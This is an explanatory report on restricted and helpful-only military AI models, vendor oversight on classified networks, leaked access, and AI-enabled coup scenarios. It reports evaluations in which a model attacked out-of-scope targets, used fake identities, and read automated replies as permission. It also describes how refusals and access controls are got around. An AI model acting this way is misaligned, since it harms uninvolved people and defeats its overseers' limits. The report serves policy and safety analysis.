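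In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Cyber almost never touched an out-of-scope service. This suggests that a developer can remove a model's refusals in one field while keeping it within its authorized scope, at least if the developer trains for both.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

A model that has kept its safety training can also fail to respect authorization. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation in which it gave models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's later analysis, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that the target relies on.

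AISI then built a simulation of similar situations and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. In each, the model has to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. The instructions list the parts of the network that are in scope, and the public internet isn't among them. Other AI models simulated the surrounding systems and people, so no real target was at risk.

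According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for or suggested this. Astra also created fake identities and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

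The AISI team picked 10 of the scenarios because Astra misbehaved most often in them during early testing. This probably didn't inflate the result by much. Astra reached the worst stage in 26 of 50 runs on those scenarios, and if the headline rate covers all 100 scenarios, the rate on the other 90 is still about 27%.

On the same 10 scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human operator could have said no, so close supervision might prevent many of these attacks, but Astra also attacked in some runs without asking.

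Clearer instructions helped. Adding "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An 8% failure rate is still far too high for a military network, where an attack on the wrong computer could hit a neutral country's systems.

Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of its behavior. A model that believes nobody can be hurt may act with less restraint. But Astra's reasons for suspicion weren't always sound. It once dismissed a string as fake because it counted 63 characters when there were 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

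OpenAI reports the opposite ranking. In its test, which was based on the Hugging Face break-in and also run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI also knew the details of the Hugging Face incident and may have trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure. Neither rate is a good estimate of what would happen in the field, but AISI's result shows that Astra's perfect score doesn't carry over to every situation.

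AISI tested Astra without its outer layer but with its trained refusals intact. The refusals did not prevent the attacks, perhaps because no user had asked for anything obviously harmful. AISI did not run the scenarios on a helpful-only version, so its results don't show whether removing the refusals would have made the attacks more common.

The test is still relevant to defense customers, including those with gated access. AISI says the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behavior, but a military cyber unit could hardly work with those classifiers on. A unit that ran Astra unattended with the classifiers off would be using it under much the same conditions as AISI did.

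### Keeping a fork up to date

A vendor that maintains a fork has to test it separately, because results for the standard model don't apply to it. An AI company that already uses a helpful-only model to measure dangerous abilities has done part of this work. Before supplying that model to a customer, the company would also need to test how accurate it is on the customer's tasks and whether it follows its instructions.

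Suitable tests may not exist. FitzGerald and colleagues had to create three sets of questions to measure military refusals, and they used ten further tests of military tasks to see what the edits had damaged. The company keeps the task tests private on national security grounds, so other researchers can't check the results, although US service members and civil servants can request an audit. Tests for classified work would be even harder to review.

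The vendor has to repeat the work at each release, because a new main model has new weights and the vendor can't simply copy the old changes across. Removing the refusals again is the easier part, and Zhao and Dong plan to keep updating *Jinx* as more advanced open models appear. Testing takes longer, especially if the customer must approve the result before using it.

Developers also have to repeat fixes across variants. If OpenAI trained Astra to stop treating automated replies as permission, for example, it would have to make the same change in GPT-6 Cyber, then check that the fix still worked in a model trained to accept attack requests.

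A fork therefore tends to lag behind the main model. GPT-6 Cyber came out in November 2026, about two months after the Astra model it is based on, and by the end of that month OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 models. A few months can matter. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's latest test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, both took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

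GPT-6 Cyber has extra training for this work, so it may lag by less than those figures suggest. A fork that only removes refusals lacks that advantage, and its users would have to choose between a newer model that refuses some of their work and an older, slower one that accepts it.

A company might avoid some of this upkeep by training one model whose refusals depend on the user. OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company trained the model so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk. In principle, a developer could use the same method to make a model refuse less for vetted users. The developer would then maintain only one set of weights, though it would still need to test both settings. But every copy would contain the permissive behavior, so a mistake in the account settings, or a prompt that successfully imitated them, could unlock it for an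 ordinary user.

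## Who can see how a model is used on a classified network?

The agency that uses the model can see everything if it keeps records and someone reads them. What the vendor can see depends on who operates the computers and what the contract allows. Anthropic could not see anything the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, and the government no longer disputes this. OpenAI says it can see much more of how its own models are used on classified networks, but the public can't check that claim.

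A classified network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet, but it can still have a cloud of shared data centers that many offices use remotely. Companies such as Amazon run some of these clouds for the government. A vendor that wants to monitor its model there needs cleared staff or its own software inside the network.

### Three hosting arrangements

In a vendor-run cloud, the AI company operates the classifiers and monitoring around the model, even if another company owns the building. In a third-party government cloud, the AI company gives the model to a cloud provider or defense contractor, which runs it for the agency. In an air-gapped or edge installation, the agency holds a copy on its own servers or on hardware in the field, and nobody outside can reach it.

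| | Vendor-run cloud | Third-party government cloud | Air-gapped or edge installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it | Claude Gov | An open model on the military's own machines |
| Who sees prompts | The agency, the vendor's classifiers and perhaps its cleared staff | The agency and perhaps the cloud operator | The agency |
| Who can update classifiers | The vendor | The operator or the agency | The agency, by hand |
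| Who can withdraw the model | The vendor or the agency | The agency or the operator | The agency |
| Who keeps logs | The vendor, the agency or both | The operator or the agency | The agency, if it has turned logging on |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its terms on logs, so the last row is an inference from who operates the machines.

A vendor that can't access the machines can still end the contract or withhold its next model, but the installed copy keeps working. When President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, Anthropic had no technical way to shorten that period.

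### What Anthropic can see

In March 2026 Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the California court that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch" for Claude on military systems. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* reports that he also said Anthropic's staff can't log in to those systems or read what users type. He said the company can provide an update only with approval from the government and its cloud provider (Amazon Web Services, according to the article). Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit much the same in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*.

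Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations. But the Pentagon, which controls the systems and was in the best position to disprove the claim, offered no evidence of a remote connection and later conceded the point.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that an installed Claude model can't change on its own. Anthropic could therefore alter the model's behavior only by supplying a replacement that the department chose to install. AIChief describes the system as air-gapped and run by a contractor, so Claude Gov has features of both the second and third arrangements in the table.

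Anthropic can't see the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor, and the court order doesn't identify anyone who reads them. If nobody at the department reads them, the monitor has no practical effect.

Anthropic would therefore learn of a forbidden use only if someone told it. The disputed remark by an Anthropic executive to a military software supplier may have been an attempt to find out, since a company that can't see prompts has to ask people how they are using its model. The department's complaint is also fair, because a supplier who asks around about a secret operation could expose it.

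Anthropic also proposed a contract on 4 March stating that the license gave it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly has a nearly identical sentence, so the disclaimer can't have been the obstacle.

The department told the court it was working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leaders couldn't change the installed models on their own. If Ramasamy's account is right, this precaution was unnecessary because they already couldn't. The lack of a kill switch did not help Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The court held that training restrictions into Claude before delivery was enough to "manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

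### What OpenAI says it can see

OpenAI says running the classifiers itself helps it "independently verify" that the Pentagon stays within OpenAI's limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Its security-cleared engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

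If that is accurate, OpenAI has the technical layer that Anthropic lacked. The court record partly supports OpenAI's complaint that competitors relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, since Anthropic had only its policy to enforce its two exclusions.

OpenAI hasn't said whether the classifiers can block a prompt or only report it, who reads the reports, or whether its own staff may see the prompt. "In the loop" could describe an engineer who examines a flagged request within minutes or a researcher who attends a monthly meeting.

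The limits are also hard to check from text alone. Suppose an analyst uploads location records for 400 phones and asks which were at a certain address on the same evening. The prompt may not show whether the owners are Americans, whether the agency bought the data or whether a court approved the search. OpenAI added a clause in March that bars "intentional" use of its models for domestic surveillance, but the analyst's intent isn't in the prompt either. Cleared staff could find out only if they were allowed to ask about the mission and someone answered.

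OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement doesn't permit. This is partly right, since a drone that loses its radio link can't reach a distant data center. But *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites an unnamed source of The Verge who says that much of the work before a strike, including identifying and tracking targets, happens in the cloud. OpenAI's classifiers might process a request to rank targets without any sign of whether a person checked the ranking before the military fired.

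### Checking OpenAI's account

Outsiders have confirmed very little of this. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section in the released contract shows only that oversight terms exist. All other information about the oversight comes from OpenAI, including the clauses it chose to publish.

Those clauses don't fully support OpenAI's description of them. In March the company announced that the agreement excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), but neither of the two clauses published with the announcement contains that exclusion. OpenAI also says the contract holds the government to current surveillance and weapons rules even if those rules later change. In the published text, however, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is dated. The rest refers to "applicable" law and directives, which a lawyer could easily read as whatever applies at the time.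 The unpublished parts of the contract may settle both points.

Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary and general counsel, told The Intercept for *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he doesn't believe the NSA exclusion is in the contract. He also doubted that the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" if a model built files on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson isn't neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But OpenAI could answer his first point by publishing one paragraph of the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security work, wrote that she was not obligated to share contract language.

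Other critics focus on the wording. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card", because an agency can say it collected Americans' data while pursuing someone else. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the vague terms let OpenAI's leaders avoid lying to employees if the Pentagon lawfully uses a model without the leaders knowing. Her point assumes that OpenAI might not know about such use, which is hard to reconcile with independent verification.

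Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, thought that either OpenAI understood the limits had no real effect, or it and the Pentagon interpreted the same contract differently. The limits may also be real and the evidence for them secret. Critics can't rule that out, but a company that wants credit for its safeguards has to provide support beyond its own assurances.

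Procurement records give outsiders another, limited way to check. Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's Cyber Command contract was active when the company announced the NSA exclusion on 2 March. The contract and the exclusion are compatible, since Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency. But Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, previously led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, so the exclusion may separate the two less cleanly than it appears to.

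Mulligan replied that the critics put too much weight on one contract provision. She wrote that OpenAI controls the models and the safety stack it deploys, and that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. The Claude Gov case supports her general point, since Anthropic had a clause and no way to enforce it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's controls work.

She also wrote that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". That is hard to reconcile with what an OpenAI spokesperson later said, that the Pentagon had proposed the clause on "minimal refusal rates" and OpenAI had rejected it. Mulligan may have meant only the final talks over the classified agreement, but her post would still have given the public the wrong idea of what the Pentagon had wanted.

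Running the computers doesn't guarantee control over the safeguards, since Google could host a model for the Pentagon and still have to loosen its filters at the customer's request. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, a Google spokesperson said the deal provides access to commercial models, partly on Google's own infrastructure, and involves no custom model development.

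More than 600 Google employees had asked the company to refuse classified work because it wouldn't be able to know how the military used its models. Even if Google did know, its reported contract language would be weak. It states that the system "is not intended for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said such wording signals that these uses are unwelcome but doesn't make them a breach of contract.

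### When the vendor can't run classifiers

When a model runs in a third-party cloud or an air-gapped installation, the vendor loses the outer layers of gated access. Its only remaining technical control is whatever it trained into the weights. A helpful-only fork lacks that control too, so only the contract and the government's own oversight limit how it is used.

A vendor can ship a classifier with the model, as Anthropic did with its risk-scoring monitor, but the customer runs it, reads its output and can presumably turn it off. The classifier also becomes outdated as users find ways around it. The agency may still find it useful, but the vendor can't rely on it.

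A customer with full access to the weights on such a network could also remove the model's trained refusals. Researchers have removed most of a model's refusals by retraining it on a few dozen examples. Under a third-party arrangement, the cloud operator may hold the weights and keep them from the agency's staff. Even with the weights, retraining would be a deliberate project involving several people, which is harder to excuse or hide than a single forbidden prompt.

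The refusals protect against some kinds of misuse better than others. A safety-trained model will probably refuse to help design a nerve agent, since the request is dangerous in almost any setting. It is much less likely to refuse to help with mass surveillance, because each step looks like ordinary analysis. Someone could ask it to clean a table of addresses, then match two lists of names, then summarize one person's travel.

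Anthropic relied on its usage policy for its two exclusions, not on Claude Gov's refusals, so a helpful-only version on an air-gapped network would remove little protection against those uses. It would remove more protection against obvious requests about pathogens, chemical weapons or attacks on civilians, which a safety-trained model can recognize from the text.

The government can also add the missing safeguards itself. An agency could run its own classifiers, limit which offices may use a permissive model, and require a second person to approve certain requests. It would know things a vendor doesn't, such as the user's orders and the list of approved targets. But the agency could switch these controls off, and outsiders can't find out whether they are in place.

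### The government's own oversight

OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the best-known Pentagon rule on military AI. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases.

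It also leaves out most of what language models do on classified networks. It covers only weapon systems, which excludes a model that summarizes intercepted messages, and it expressly excludes cyber capabilities. A military cyber operator who asks a model for attack code would have to look to other rules, such as the laws of war and the unit's own orders. A model that recommends targets to a human is a borderline case, because the human still officially makes the decision. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions, but that assurance doesn't show how long they take or how often they disagree with the model.

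The Pentagon writes the directive and can change it. The January 2026 policy introduced the any-lawful-use term under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" on responsible AI. OpenAI's contract cites the directive by date, which may protect that contract against a weaker later version but wouldn't protect other companies' contracts.

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal auditor, can demand records, interview staff and report to Congress, and unlike a vendor can ask what an operation was for. But the law lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry that touches sensitive operations or intelligence if he judges this necessary for national security, though he must then tell Congress. This makes the oversight less reliable when the secretary himself is under suspicion. The president can also remove an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's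 in January 2025.

An audit depends on logs of the prompt, the answer, the user's identity, the model version and what the user did next. On an edge device, the log may stay on the device until someone collects it, or be lost with the device. If the unit that used the model also keeps the only log, it controls the evidence about its own conduct. The former Pentagon official quoted by The Intercept raised a related problem, asking whether a one-star general could report misuse upward without the defense secretary reassigning them.

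Congress can refuse money, hold hearings and require the department to report to it. For example, before using its power to exclude a supplier under § 3252, the department had to tell congressional committees which milder measures it had considered and why they wouldn't work. In the Anthropic dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth sent six identical notices with no such discussion. The court ruled on this failure because Anthropic had the money and standing to sue. A person wrongly included in an AI-assisted surveillance file would probably never know about it, and so couldn't sue over it.

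Congress can uncover secret surveillance programs, but it often depends on officials to answer honestly or on someone to leak. Senator Ron Wyden's office helped reveal that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without warrants. But when Wyden asked in 2013 whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, the director of national intelligence answered "No, sir", then "Not wittingly". Edward Snowden's leaks showed within months that this was false.

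### The argument for government control

The main argument for leaving these controls with the government is that officers answer to elected leaders. The Pentagon used this democratic argument against Anthropic, and Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces.

Some critics of military AI agree that military decisions belong to the state. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that she finds it worrying when private corporations make decisions in war "that are ultimately state obligations". Among these she included decisions about targeting recommendations and the guardrails that constrain a military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

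There are also practical arguments against letting vendors monitor and block requests. If four vendors run four sets of classifiers, a commander may get a different answer depending on which model the office uses. Letting vendor staff read prompts increases the number of people who know about secret operations. And a company that could block requests during a war would have leverage over the government, even if it never intended to use it.

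Judges are reluctant to provide this oversight themselves. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it was wary of "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

These arguments are strong against letting a vendor block a lawful operation in progress, but weaker against letting someone outside the operation see what happened, because reading a log afterward doesn't stop a mission. They also depend on elected officials being able to find out what the military does with the models. On a classified network, voters can't find out, courts rarely do, and members of Congress learn mainly what the department tells them.

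They don't require a vendor to sell every kind of model either. If a company declines to build a helpful-only fork, the government can still buy from a competitor or modify an open model. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors to choose from.

The government could keep full control and still separate the people who use a model from those who check its use. It could send a copy of every log to the inspector general's office and have cleared staff there run the classifiers that the vendor can't. Congress could require regular reports on what those staff find, including how often units switch off safeguards. The vendor wouldn't see any prompts, and commanders wouldn't need its permission.

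## How could access leak, or be misused by people who hold it?

Someone can abuse a restricted model without having its weights. An outsider may get into an account that has access, or an approved user may use the model for an unauthorized purpose. Verifying who is using an account helps against outsiders but not against approved users who misuse their access.

### The Mythos Preview case

The best-known report of leaked access to a restricted model concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then providing to only about 40 organizations. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg based the story on one unnamed person and documents it had viewed.

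One member of the group that accessed Anthropic's Mythos model without authorization reportedly worked for a contractor and had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, the group guessed the model's online location from the format of earlier Anthropic models and from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company. If that is right, the contractor's account gave access to more than its work required, and Mythos was protected partly by the secrecy of an address that outsiders could guess.

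Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems, and it does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group asked only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. TechRadar reports that the group had no interest in attacks. Either way, a classifier that looks for attack code would not flag a request for a website. To catch this group, Anthropic would have had to notice something odd about the account, such as a contractor account using a model that nobody had assigned to it.

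David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, he estimates that thousands of people had access through the approved companies. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, whether through carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak is then:

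- with 40 people, 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%
- with 3,000 people, 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and colleagues' risks aren't really independent, but a vendor that approves whole organizations should plan for leaks. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have broken in is a guess. The forum group started with a contractor's account, although a foreign intelligence service would have far more time and money to obtain one.

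### Stolen and resold accounts

Criminals already trade in access to ordinary AI models. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), relaying a Financial Times story, reports that Google's threat researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models for sale at discounts of up to 97%. AI companies close accounts that show signs of abuse, so some sellers promise to replace a banned login for free.

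Some buyers use stolen access to AI models for hacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a tool called MONST3R-AI. The buyer gives it a list of targets and stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the account owner's expense. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security firm Bitsight could not verify. The article's statement that this setup sidesteps the provider's safety training is doubtful as a general claim, because a stolen key gives the thief the same access as the account's owner, to the same model with the same trained refusals.

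A thief with the key to an ordinary account can use the ordinary model for free, but one with the key to a Daybreak Red account could use a variant that accepts nearly all attack requests. None of the published research shows a Red account for sale. A seller would also struggle to replace a banned account, because OpenAI approves Red customers one organization at a time.

Thieves can get into an account without its password. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) summarizes a study by the identity security company Okta. Malware on a user's computer can copy session tokens, the pieces of data that keep a browser logged in. A thief with a valid token can take over a session that has already passed the login and the second identity check. Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of tokens that still worked, though many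 were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins.

The physical security key that OpenAI requires for individual Daybreak accounts stops someone who has only the password, but it may not stop someone with a stolen access token. The list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber is a better defense against token theft, because the thief would have to connect through the customer's network.

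Users can also expose their work by buying access from a reseller. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access While Its Operator Sees Every Customer* (2026) reports on a service that pooled accounts with free cloud credits and charged 5–15% of the official price. It had 881 users, and its operator could read everything they typed. A programmer at a defense contractor who used such a service to save money would let its operator read the contractor's work.

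Stolen access may become less important to ordinary criminals as open models improve. Bitsight found that discussion of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on criminal forums between February and August 2026, and that some forum members remove the models' refusals themselves. These users don't need an account, and no provider can ban them. Restricted models remain attractive to anyone who needs abilities that open models lack, probably foreign intelligence services more than ordinary criminals.

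An air-gapped network blocks most of these routes, since a stolen key is useless to someone who can't reach the server. But an intruder who gets in may keep access longer, because the vendor can't spot unusual traffic or close the account. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, warned that organizations new to AI may mistake a sudden jump in computing use for normal growth. An agency that had just installed a model would have the same difficulty.

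### What a clearance does and doesn't test

A security clearance is an official's prediction that a person will be loyal and reliable, based on an investigation of their foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal record and past handling of secrets. The decision holds for years. The government now also checks some records continuously, such as arrests, but these may not show that an employee has started misusing a work system.

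A cleared person may open a classified file only if their job also requires it, a rule officials call need to know. This rule is harder to apply to a model. An agency can limit which files the model retrieves for each user, but the ability to write attack code or explain a pathogen is in the weights, so every user can draw on it unless the model refuses or a control outside the model blocks them.

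Jack Teixeira's case shows that vetting and supervision can both fail. He was a junior IT specialist in an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He received a top-secret clearance in 2021, although his high school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and racial threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit. In 2022 and early 2023 he shared classified reports, many of them about the war in Ukraine, on the chat platform Discord.

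His superiors noticed in September 2022 that he was taking notes on intelligence reports, and in October they told him to stop his "deep dives" into classified material. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his job, but he kept his access. The Air Force inspector general later found that some members of his unit had deliberately withheld what they knew, and that reporting it would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

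The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, a week after the leak became national news. Access logs already held evidence that helped link him to a leaked document. He received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024.

The NSA's cases are a closer parallel because they involved queries to a powerful system. In 2013 its inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. One new user, who had passed the agency's vetting, searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a review of the logs exposed him four days later. Another vetted employee had listened to foreign women's phone calls for about five years before a woman he was seeing reported her suspicions.

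### One rogue analyst under three designs

Suppose an analyst on a military cyber team has a valid account and asks the model for three things his job doesn't require: a record of his former partner's movements, code to break into a private company, and instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The table compares gated access in a vendor-run cloud with two forks on an air-gapped network. The cyber-only fork is a reduced-refusal model trained to accept attack requests.

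| | Gated access | Cyber-only fork | Helpful-only fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner's movements | Probably helps if he splits the job into ordinary steps | Same | Helps even if he states his purpose |
| Break-in code | Helps if his tier allows attack work | Helps | Helps |
| Pathogen instructions | Refuses, and a classifier flags the request | Refuses | Helps |
| Logs | The vendor, the agency or both may keep them | Only the agency can keep them | Only the agency can keep them |
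| What a supervisor would see | Possibly an alert about the pathogen | A refusal, if the agency searches its logs for refusals | Nothing, unless someone reads the logs or the agency runs a classifier |
| Reach of the harm | Surveillance and hacking, until the vendor or agency suspends him | Surveillance and hacking, until the agency notices | Any subject the model knows, until the agency notices |

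Some of these differences come from how the model is hosted. If a vendor served a helpful-only fork from its own cloud with classifiers around it, the last column would look much more like the first.

The two designs differ least on requests for attack code and for searches about people. Under either design, the agency has to check the target of the attack code against the analyst's orders. For searches about people, it could require a case number and have someone check a sample of the searches.

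The two forks differ on the pathogen request. The cyber-only fork refuses it, and the refusal is also a useful warning. A cyber team should trigger very few refusals about biology, so someone could read them all, and that review might expose the analyst's other two requests. A helpful-only model produces no refusals to review. The agency could recover most of the benefit by running a biology classifier alongside the helpful-only model, as long as nobody switched the classifier off.

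The value of a log also depends on how quickly harm follows the logged request. A review after four days can stop an analyst who plans to track someone for months. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would probably need to ask the model many more questions, so a review could also catch them in time. But an attack on the wrong computer may be over in minutes, before anyone reviews the log.

### When the misuser is in charge

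These controls assume that the analyst has a superior who would object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought, consider what could happen if the misuser runs the institution. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The part of their argument that bears on models without refusals goes roughly as follows:

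1. Seizing power has always required many people. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or expose it.
2. Advanced AI could do much of that work, so a plotter would need to persuade far fewer people.
3. A few leaders could end up with sole access to the best systems. An executive might demand unmonitored use for the sake of productivity, and a president might demand it for national security.
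4. If those systems also refuse nothing, the plotter may never have to ask anyone, human or machine, who would say no.

The argument concerns future systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The report, published in April 2025, described the capabilities needed as far beyond those of existing models. Several of its scenarios also require fully autonomous weapons to be in wide use, though not throughout the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

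The report describes lesser abuses that would be much easier to carry out. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labor, a leader could investigate every political opponent for minor offenses while ignoring allies. Model refusals would be a weak defense, because each step is ordinary legal work. The danger comes mostly from replacing officials who might have objected, and even a safety-trained model could replace them.

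Refusals could matter more at the planning stage. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might consider a coup only after a superintelligent helpful-only model identified seizing power as the best way to reach the leader's goals. The model might then supply a plan that let the leader deny wrongdoing. Some leaders might never attempt a coup without access to such a model.

### Forethought's advice on helpful-only models

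The report recommends that AI companies allow access to models that lack guardrails only through an interface that logs and monitors every use, or with permission from several people. It also suggests not training such models at all. A company that needs one for a safety test could make it for that purpose and perhaps delete it afterward. These controls should apply even to the company's most senior executives.

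In *AI-enabled coups*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the report, a commenter suggests that companies may be able to train useful models without producing a helpful-only one along the way, and someone replies that this is plausible. But anyone with permission to fine-tune a model can remove its refusals, and technical staff routinely fine-tune models. The report acknowledges this gap and calls for more research on it.

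Giving a defense agency a permanent helpful-only fork would go against the advice not to train these models, but the agency could still follow the rest of the advice. Deciding how many people should have access is harder. Davidson and colleagues think that giving a dangerous capability to a single actor creates a very high risk of a coup, while sharing it carelessly could help terrorists or foreign adversaries. They recommend sharing such capabilities with several trusted bodies, including auditors and both the executive and legislative branches. They want military capabilities to be shared little but overseen by more than one part of government.

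*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to Mythos with a scenario in which someone hacks many autonomous weapons at once. About 40 organizations had Mythos Preview, so it is a poor example of exclusive access, but sharing it that widely also made a leak more likely. A helpful-only model that only one Pentagon office could use would be less likely to leak and would fit the report's warning much better.

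### Replies to the coup argument

A model that can refuse to help with a coup may also refuse a lawful order. Davidson and colleagues concede that it isn't clear how an AI system should interpret the law when authorities disagree about it, and that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity. Coup attempts are also extremely rare in established democracies, while lawful orders that sound alarming are common in any army, so a model that flagged every such order as suspicious would nearly always be wrong. A short list of refusals would get in the way much less, because few legitimate tasks require a model to plant a secret loyalty in another AI system or to switch off its own logging.

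Whoever writes that list gains some power too, and at present a company's unelected executives would write it. The coup report strengthens this objection by counting those executives among the likeliest plotters. A company that can train refusals into a military model might also train in a hidden loyalty to itself. The report recommends outside audits, several competing suppliers, and published rules for how models should behave, with parts redacted for military versions. Choosing a model's refusals also gives a company less power than commanding it would, because refusals can only block tasks. Congress could take the choice away from companies by requiring the same few refusals from every supplier.

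The Pentagon could also reply that the armed forces already guard against a rogue commander. Orders usually pass through several officers, military lawyers review operations, and service members have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. This is a good answer for now, because language models mostly give advice, and a general with a helpful-only chatbot still needs soldiers who agree to follow him. The answer gets weaker as AI systems take over the jobs of those soldiers and officers, which is the situation the report is about.

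Human checks can also fail when the people responsible for them are still in place, as they did in Teixeira's unit. One remedy is to build the check into the equipment. Launching a nuclear missile from a silo takes two officers acting together, and an agency could similarly set up a helpful-only model so that nobody, including the commander, can open a session alone.

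## What would a thief gain from stealing the weights?

A thief who copied the standard model's weights would get most of what a permissive fork offers. Classifiers, account checks and logs run outside the weights, so the copy would not include them. It would include the trained refusals, but the thief can remove those at modest cost.

RAND (2024) compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also need computing hardware and the model's architecture, though they might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

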